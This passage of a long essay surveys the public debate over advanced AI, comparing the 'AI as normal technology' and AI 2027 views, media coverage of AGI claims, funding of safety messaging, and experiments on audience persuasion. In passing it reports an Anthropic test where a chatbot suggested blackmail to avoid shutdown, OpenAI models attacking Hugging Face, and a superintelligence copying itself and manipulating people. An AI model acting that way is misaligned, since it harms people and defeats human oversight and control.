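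Their questions about money and power apply even if AI proves powerful. O'Sullivan points out that if AGI arrives, private companies will keep the profits, and if it doesn't, the public will bear some of the cost of the data centres and of the industrial policy built around them. One precedent is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and which failed even by its own standards.

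### Normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, came out in the same month, April 2025. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They contrast this view with that of utopian and dystopian writers, who tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. The word "normal" has caused some confusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) explained that he expects changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and that the word doesn't put AI on a level with a hammer or a toothbrush.

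The argument divides technological change into three stages, which are invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, gives a legal example. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and a later stage in which people adapt to the technology.

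Factories took a long time to adapt to electricity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which gained them little. The large gains came decades later, when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Managers and workers had to learn how to do this, and better generators were no substitute for that learning.

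The time from discovery to economic effect is roughly the sum of the three stages. Suppose invention takes 5 years, innovation 5 and diffusion 20, for a total of 30. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total is

0.5 + 5 + 20 = 25.5 years

If AI also makes innovation ten times faster, the total is still 21 years. It falls to 3 years only if diffusion becomes ten times faster too. Diffusion depends on people changing how they work, on regulators, and on courts deciding who is liable for mistakes.

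The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that such limits no longer matter. Its route to superintelligence also doesn't depend at first on the slowest stage, adoption by other businesses, because AI companies can use their own systems to automate their research.

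Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two sides can agree on a compromise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to those who hold them. They also find it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

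Two months later the teams published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about the next decade, which one side thought might bring superintelligence and tiny self-running factories and the other thought might bring steady economic growth. But both teams agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted independent audits, governments able to track what companies were doing, and no AI self-improvement without monitoring.

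In 2026 Narayanan stated the view more conditionally, telling the Seoul audience that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it, because no milestone reached in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes the view harder to refute but less informative. It would be consistent with self-improvement bringing superintelligence next year, so readers can't use it to judge how likely that is.

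In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study AI self-improvement as well as the obstacles to adopting AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. In METR's November tests, AI was also weak at designing research. Both results suggest that AI is not yet improving itself in a loop without human researchers, though neither rules out AI greatly speeding them up, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic.

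The view of AI as normal technology has done well on jobs so far. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called whether AI is normal the fundamental question. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that Thompson accepted their account of the labour market because US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and even some jobs that had seemed easy to automate were growing. A critical post from the same month, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about work in 2035, but says their predictions that AI would be little better than trained people at forecasting and persuasion are already failing.

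Thompson disagreed with their view of danger and argued that the risks from AI justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never based that view on slow adoption. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. In such cases, the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it is taken before any harm has occurred, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They want stronger reasons for a measure the more of these conditions it meets. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, to keeping dangerous models out of people's hands, because rivals can match the best models within months. But defences take time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have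 been slow to invest in them.

The word "normal" is also a frame, and it has drawn objections from opposite sides. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that the word is wrong if Narayanan expects AI to replace people in much of their work over a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) points out in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI normal is a very different rhetorical move. Calling something snake oil encourages people to reject it, whereas they usually get used to what is normal.

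The essay has nevertheless come to represent one of the two standard positions in public debate. *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes that the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein used it and *AI 2027* to represent two visions of the coming years. Narayanan was later Klein's guest on *Intelligence Isn't Power* (October 2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Presenting only these two positions makes the debate easy to follow, but it leaves out people who expect fast progress and slow adoption, a combination that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now consider likely.

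### Whether current methods can reach superintelligence

Newport goes further than Narayanan and denies that the leading companies can build superintelligence. He wrote on 10 September 2026, the day after Anthropic employees posted that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. If it is, he said, it is "many, many key technical innovations away", and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls self-improvement an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

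Many researchers used to agree with much of this. In the AAAI survey of early 2025, 84 percent of respondents said that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI. Nobody has a tested recipe for superintelligence, but companies no longer rely only on making models larger. They also train models by reinforcement learning and run them as agents. Newport's complaint about self-improvement was a fair criticism of Good's original argument, but it is less fair now that METR has measured the speed-up at Anthropic. Within about two months of Newport's post, an AI-assisted proof had also settled the Riemann hypothesis.

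None of this proves that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and the rejected research papers are a reason for doubt. But Newport's flat denial is justified only if the companies face an obstacle they can't overcome, and his post doesn't identify one. Several missing innovations might take human researchers decades to find, or a few years if AI helps.

Newport thinks the belief in superintelligence is dangerous even if it is false, because people who think they are in a race for humanity's future care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's haste to reach a milestone in hacking. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more harm of that kind, not extinction, and wants outside intervention to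 stop it. He therefore agrees with the people he calls true believers that the companies need restraining.

### Distraction

In 2023 a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public assesses risk, quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". O'Sullivan makes the same complaint, citing handheld devices that time warehouse workers' movements and bathroom breaks, and poorly paid moderators who watch scenes of violence and abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. He argues that debating a machine that doesn't exist takes time away from these problems.

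Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each person saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

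Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
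| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed this correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if every effect were zero, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce about three or four false positives (69 × 0.05).

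The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures imply that Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

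These ratings don't force a choice between the two kinds of harm, however, since someone can give both a nine. The critics are mostly concerned with limited resources, such as parliamentary time, research grants and newspaper space. The participants also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes put the finding modestly, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

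Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence for distraction, because it put its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, and the order shows that a government can address present and future harms together but may act more forcefully on one than the other. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be some trade-off. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

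They examined two other popular arguments against talk of extinction. One is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as greed, carelessness and credulity, so working on those failings is enough. They answered that this is either trivial, because people can trace almost any technological accident to a human failing, or incomplete, because nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying how a catastrophe might happen.

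The other argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. Schmidt once suggested that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and turn it off, though he has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Swoboda and colleagues think such chances would be of little use once superintelligence existed, because it could copy itself, break into other systems and manipulate people. Their conclusion partly follows from how they define superintelligence, and they don't show that anyone will build a system that fits the definition.

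They are more convincing about the chance to stop beforehand. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and competing companies would have to agree not to build it. No leading company paused in 2023, and OpenAI at first thought its models' attack on Hugging Face was an ordinary security matter.

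## How newspapers, films and online video pass the case on

Few people read METR's reports, *AI 2027* or the replies to them. Most hear about advanced AI from newspapers, podcasts or videos. The people who make these have to choose a headline, explain AGI in a sentence and decide whom to interview, and their choices can change a claim substantially even when every quotation is accurate.

### Two columnists in March 2025

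In early March 2025, Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast. Klein began by saying that person after person from AI companies and government had told him AGI was about to arrive. They used to expect it in 5 to 15 years and now expected it in two or three. He thought they were right.

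Klein offered some evidence of his own. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, had produced a brief on the US constitution and party politics in minutes, and he judged it at least as good as the median of what his research teams could do in days. People at firms that write a lot of software had told him they expected machines to write most code by the end of that year or the next. Buchanan had no product to sell when he worked in the White House, and he relied on trend lines he had seen there.

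Buchanan was more cautious about AGI than the title suggests. He disliked the term. After giving the standard definition, he said "I don't know that we'll quite see that" in the next four years, though he expected something like it. When Klein asked if he meant systems that could replace people in demanding jobs, he agreed but added "or key parts" of such jobs. The table follows the claim from the conversation to *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the technology critic Max Read that the Columbia Journalism Review published in April.

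| Where the claim appeared | What AGI would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, in conversation | Almost any mental task a person can do | Perhaps not quite within four years |
| Klein's introduction | Basically anything people do at a computer, better than most of them | Two to three years |
| Episode description | Beat people at almost any mental task | A couple of years |
| Title | No definition | "Coming" |
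| CJR's summary | Match or exceed people at any mental task | Two to three years |

Changing "do" to "beat" raised the standard, and CJR dropped "almost", so a single exception would now disqualify a system. The title changed the most, using "the government" for one adviser who had left office six weeks earlier and "knows" for what he expected. Editors often write titles, so Klein may not be responsible.

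Klein also said his sources had come to him independently. But many people in this field work at the same few companies and see the same models, and his sources had chosen to contact him. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen. Suppose 200 people know the subject well and 40 of them think AGI is imminent. If half of those 40 contact a columnist, and only 4 of the other 160 do, the columnist hears the warning from 20 of 24 callers, or 83 percent, though only 20 percent of the experts hold that view. A columnist can correct for this by also contacting experts who didn't call.

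Ten days after the podcast, Roose (2025) wrote in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* that AI had started surpassing people in mathematics, coding, medical diagnosis and other fields. He predicted that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. A company could fulfil this prediction by announcing AGI whether or not it had built it, so a reader who remembers only "AGI, 2026 or 2027" remembers a bolder forecast than Roose made. He expected arguments over whether it was "real" AGI, but thought they would mostly not matter, because people would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way.

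Roose had already urged readers to take AI's potential and risks seriously in *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* (Roose, 2022), published a few months before ChatGPT came out. He was early and largely right about the pace of progress, but his 2025 column was weaker evidence that something had changed than the same column from a former sceptic would have been.

### What the critics thought was missing

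Read told CJR that the term "AGI" has no agreed definition and makes people picture Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch, when companies are continually improving and deploying AI. He accepted that people in the industry talk this way, but thought journalists should keep some distance from them. He also said that companies gain from the term. It helps them raise money, and OpenAI's contract at the time let it end its partnership with Microsoft once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Read said journalists could drop the term without claiming that AI doesn't work.

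Klein had assured listeners that AI was "not Web3", the set of cryptocurrency projects that were supposed to remake the internet, but he did not say how he could tell. Read wanted a prominent believer in AI to explain why crypto had failed to deliver what its promoters promised and why AI would be different. The request was fair, and Read had partly answered it in his own newsletter a month earlier. He conceded there that AI's output had become much more reliable since 2022 and that many people with no stake in the industry now found it useful. He used it himself to transcribe recordings.

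Read also questioned Klein's evidence in the newsletter. He gave little weight to insiders' dates for AGI because they had been whispering about it for years. He quoted Narayanan's view that people were impressed by the look of a Deep Research report and forgot how hard it is to check ten pages of facts. Klein had not told listeners how he checked his own report. Read added in a footnote that Klein's first example was a tool that might replace people who work for him, and that AI seems to make people "think like bosses".

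In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero and complained that Klein's episode had hardly considered the case against it. Neither Klein nor his guest, Buchanan, mentioned that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had disappointed many reviewers after years of work, that Microsoft's chief executive had called AI's effect on economic output minimal so far, or that companies had been promising driverless cars for a decade. Marcus praised Buchanan for calling for "intellectual humility". Klein replied by email that Buchanan had probably meant humility about what to do, more than about when AGI would come, and Marcus granted that Klein might be right.

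Events since then have supported Klein's evidence more than his critics'. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, within the time his sources gave, though those companies are far from typical. Read had written that evidence of a slowdown was growing, and Marcus treated GPT-4.5 as a sign of one, but no slowdown followed. Klein's forecast of AGI itself runs until March 2028. But a listener in March 2025 could not have known any of this, and would have understood the uncertainty better after hearing ten minutes from someone like Marcus.

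Some journalists think seeking an opposing voice can do harm. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 published by Nieman Lab, Hashim recalled that the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made climate change was real and dangerous. Reporters then spent decades giving both sides of a question on which scientists largely agreed. Hashim feared that they were repeating the mistake by dismissing AGI as marketing. The comparison is a reason not to dismiss AGI, since a reporter can take a possibility seriously without endorsing it. But it does not justify leaving sceptics out, because AI researchers have no similar agreement about when AGI might arrive. Hashim acknowledged that the people who expect it soon could be wrong.

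A year later, in February 2026, Read noted in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that enthusiasts seldom spoke of AGI any more, although the technology now fit the term better. They compared AI to Covid instead, as Shumer did. Read slightly preferred this, because he saw a pandemic as a process that people have lived through and AGI as a day of judgement. He also thought opinion was settling on AI as "transformative but not apocalyptic". But that September, warnings of extinction from inside Anthropic were in the news.

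### How the odds disappear

Writers can easily drop probabilities when addressing a general audience, though some keep them. In the New York Times newsletter *We’re already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) reported that between a third and a half of leading AI researchers had given at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. Readers can see from this how many researchers were worried and how much, which they couldn't from "experts fear AI could kill us all". Wallace-Wells himself thought AI probably wouldn't remake the world.

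Dowd (2025), in *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, a column for the same newspaper, described Soares's efforts to warn members of Congress and then stated as fact, without attribution, that "an Armageddon is coming". Soares would agree, but most of the researchers in the survey would not. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) attributes the warning to "doomers", a label that makes it easier to dismiss. Both versions leave out the odds of catastrophe, so readers have to decide without them whether to panic or ridicule the warning.

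Headlines can also turn one person's range of dates into a single year. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), the Times columnist Ross Douthat talked to Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was then 2028. The interview also ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

Each retelling also puts the reader further from the source. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had no space to explain the technology and sent readers to a podcast in which Roose explained AI and the labour market. Roose relies partly on what people in the industry tell him, so the two columnists and the engineers they depend on are not independent sources.

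Press coverage can also become a credential. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna read aloud the author biographies from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's biography linked to a Time magazine list that included him and to a New York Times profile by Roose. Journalists write about people who seem important, and the articles then make those people seem more important to the next journalist. Kokotajlo's better qualification is that many of the forecasts he made in 2021 came true.

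### What newspapers cover most

A single column is weak evidence about coverage as a whole, so researchers code thousands of articles. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied coverage in the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. They searched more than three million articles and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was and whether it expressed particular hopes or fears.

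Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control more than tripled from the 1980s, but the fear remained rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about 19 percent of the labels were wrong. If the same rate applied to fear of losing control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Errors spread evenly over the years would not produce a rising trend, but with so few cases the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

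That history ends before ChatGPT's launch. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a comparison of newspaper headlines from before and after the launch, which found that they became more numerous and more negative.

In a larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which harms news coverage prioritizes. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories.

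| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, or 7.2 percent of those that described any harm and under 3 percent of all the articles about AI. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, at least when measured by the amount of coverage. The figures for small categories are less certain than those for large ones. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own for 1,060 harms and found that it had put 14.6 percent in a plainly wrong category. Their software also failed to collect most of the articles it looked for,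 often because of paywalls.

Both right-leaning and left-leaning outlets mentioned the threat of extinction, in 9.1 percent and 6.8 percent of their articles respectively. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. When right-leaning outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they tended to describe loss of control or the end of humanity, while left-leaning ones described chatbots with weak safeguards. The researchers gave examples of this contrast but did not count cases.

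Anthis and colleagues used software to find groups of words that appear in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, then named the groups themselves. Newspapers wrote relatively more about components of AI, such as smart-home devices, and Twitter users wrote relatively more about issues such as European law. In the newspapers, "dystopian" belonged to the same group as "science fiction", and a group the researchers labelled as campaigns about existential risk contained "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Newspaper readers were therefore likely to encounter the idea of advanced AI alongside science fiction and autonomous weapons.

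Their 57 interviews with AI professionals also suggest that simplification begins before journalists are involved. Many struggled to explain their work to relatives, clients or colleagues, and some gave up on accuracy, including one woman who told her family she sold data. Several found it hard to keep up with the field, including a policy specialist who joked in 2023 that he had trouble thinking beyond the weekend.

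These studies don't contradict Read's charge that the Times was driving a cycle of hype. They count articles, and one prominent column can reach more people than hundreds of routine reports. The two newer datasets also stop in 2024, before Klein's interview.

### Podcasts, a documentary and paid videos

Podcasts give a guest an hour to add qualifications, as Buchanan did, though more people see the title than listen to the end. Some series now tell the whole story of advanced AI. *The Last Invention*, whose name echoes I. J. Good's remark about the ultraintelligent machine, had Klein as a guest. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (Andy and Matt), its hosts promised to discuss how he draws his conclusions, which the March 2025 interview had mostly left out.

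*The AI Doc*, a documentary released in 2026, brought the subject to cinemas. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks researchers and company leaders what kind of world his child will live in. The subtitle, *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, suggests both hope and fear. By April people had viewed the trailer 5.8 million times on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, though trailer views don't show how many people saw the film or what they thought of it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who appears prominently in the trailer, runs a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He advises others to avoid jargon, and tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die".

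Campaigners have also started paying people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Together, these two videos got about 400 times as many views as ControlAI's own channel, and most of their viewers had presumably come for something other than AI safety. View counts don't measure how much of a video people watched or whether it changed their minds.

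An alarming but accurate title can also bring an online video more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Viewers who see only the title don't learn that the detail came from a test or that the main result was about blackmail.

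Strong language about AI's dangers has also been blamed for violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The campaign group PauseAI, whose online forum the suspect had used, condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* responds that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to similar violence against oil executives. One attack is too little evidence to show whether such warnings make violence more likely.

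### Who pays for the coverage

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety, and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks if 60 percent of what they publish in that time is about AI's effects on society. The nonprofit Tarbell pays for reporting on AI. It has taken money from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Hashim, who edits Transformer, was Tarbell's grants director.

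The investor Marc Andreessen calls such work "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", and Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. They have a point about selection, because a sponsor can influence the public without changing a script. It can choose creators who already share its concern, or pay for more videos on its subject than creators would otherwise make. Viewers may then think a danger is more pressing because they keep hearing about it.

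The recipients reply that sponsors pay for a subject but don't dictate the conclusion. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and has interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel without sponsorship. Hashim argues that important stories go unreported because newsrooms can't afford to cover them. Transformer has also published a long article criticising the safety movement as insular. This is some evidence of editorial freedom, although the article's proposed remedy was for the movement to reach more people.

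The industry spends heavily as well. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's programme would take over 60 years to spend the lower figure. But the committees' money is for elections and the institute's is for media, and the comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of dollars that donors worried about AI have given to research groups, think tanks and other nonprofits over the past decade.

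News publishers have their own ties to AI companies. Vox Media, which owns New York magazine, licenses its articles to OpenAI. Read told CJR that when he wrote for the magazine, he asked to be left out of the deal, but its lawyers said he couldn't be and that they couldn't tell him how OpenAI would use his work. The New York Times has an opposing financial interest because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, yet its columnists were among the most prominent people announcing AGI. The Inquirer's report on sponsored creators discloses that the Washington Post has a partnership with OpenAI. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, which they can't do with a sponsor they don't know about.

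Two of the safety movement's main donors, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in the AI company Anthropic. Kokotajlo denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that some are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

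## What experiments show about the effect on audiences

To learn how a message affects its audience, researchers have to question the same people before and after it, or give different people different messages and compare their answers. View counts don't measure this effect. Several teams have run such studies on messages about AI, mostly with Americans.

The experiments mostly measured how much AI worries people and whether they are willing to do anything about it. They provide little evidence on whether people believe advanced AI is near or how salient it is to them. These four outcomes are distinct, though campaigners and reporters often conflate them. Someone might expect AGI by 2030 and look forward to it, or worry a great deal about AI and still vote based on food prices.

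People are also more likely to say they will act than to do so. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition about policy on AI and automation, but when the survey ended with a link to the petition on Change.org, about 3 percent of the sample signed it. The share would probably be even lower in ordinary life, where few people get a link to a petition just after a survey has made them think about its subject.

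In an experiment within the same survey, the researchers randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, or to read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were also about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. The statements were about jobs and productivity, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a claim that AGI is coming.

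### Ranking messages

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, tested which messages people thought would move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which 1,063 Americans took on 20 and 21 October 2025. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

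The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. If someone picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, the researchers know that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. People also can't call everything "very important", as they often do on rating scales. A simple score for each message is

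(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

With 1,063 people seeing 60 messages each, every message appeared about 3,500 times.

Of the six message themes, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Only three messages represented each theme, which is very few. A single line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health, which was about zero without it.

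A ranking like this can't show that a message changed anyone's mind. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero whether all of them are persuasive or none is. A message about jobs could rank above one about extinction because it raises the share of readers who would sign a petition from 10 to 30 percent, while the other raises it from 10 to 25. It could also rank higher if neither message changed the share and people merely found the one about jobs less irritating. The test also asked people to predict their own behaviour, and the Change.org experiment gives reason to distrust such predictions. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

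The result is still useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message. But a message about jobs doesn't have to mention advanced AI, so its success is weak evidence that people will accept the rest of the case. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that the rules prompted by everyday harms would also reduce catastrophic risks, for example by requiring independent audits and tests before release. They admit that campaigns about these harms might achieve no more than an age limit for chatbots.

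### Arguments and the estimates people give

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person gave their p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their p(doom) again.

In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen, so it isn't certain that the arguments had any effect. Starting estimates also depended on how people answered. They were much lower among people who chose from a set of ranges, two of which were below 5 percent, than among those who typed a number or moved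 a slider.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though only two arguments did less to raise their estimates. People can evidently call an argument compelling without being persuaded by it, which is another reason for caution about the MaxDiff scores.

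The argument from expert opinion did worst, although it is among the most common in public. A reader of the post offered a good explanation. The argument included expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5 percent, but the median participant had already said 11 percent, so someone who trusted the experts would have had reason to lower their estimate. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Comparing AI to a second intelligent species was less effective.

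In an earlier poll of 40 people, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. The samples are tiny, and AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", but the reversal suggests that one-sided messages may not have the same effect once people also hear counterarguments.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to a debate. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may understand human goals better. Soares replied to these immediately, which was not possible with the written counterarguments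 in the AI Impacts poll.

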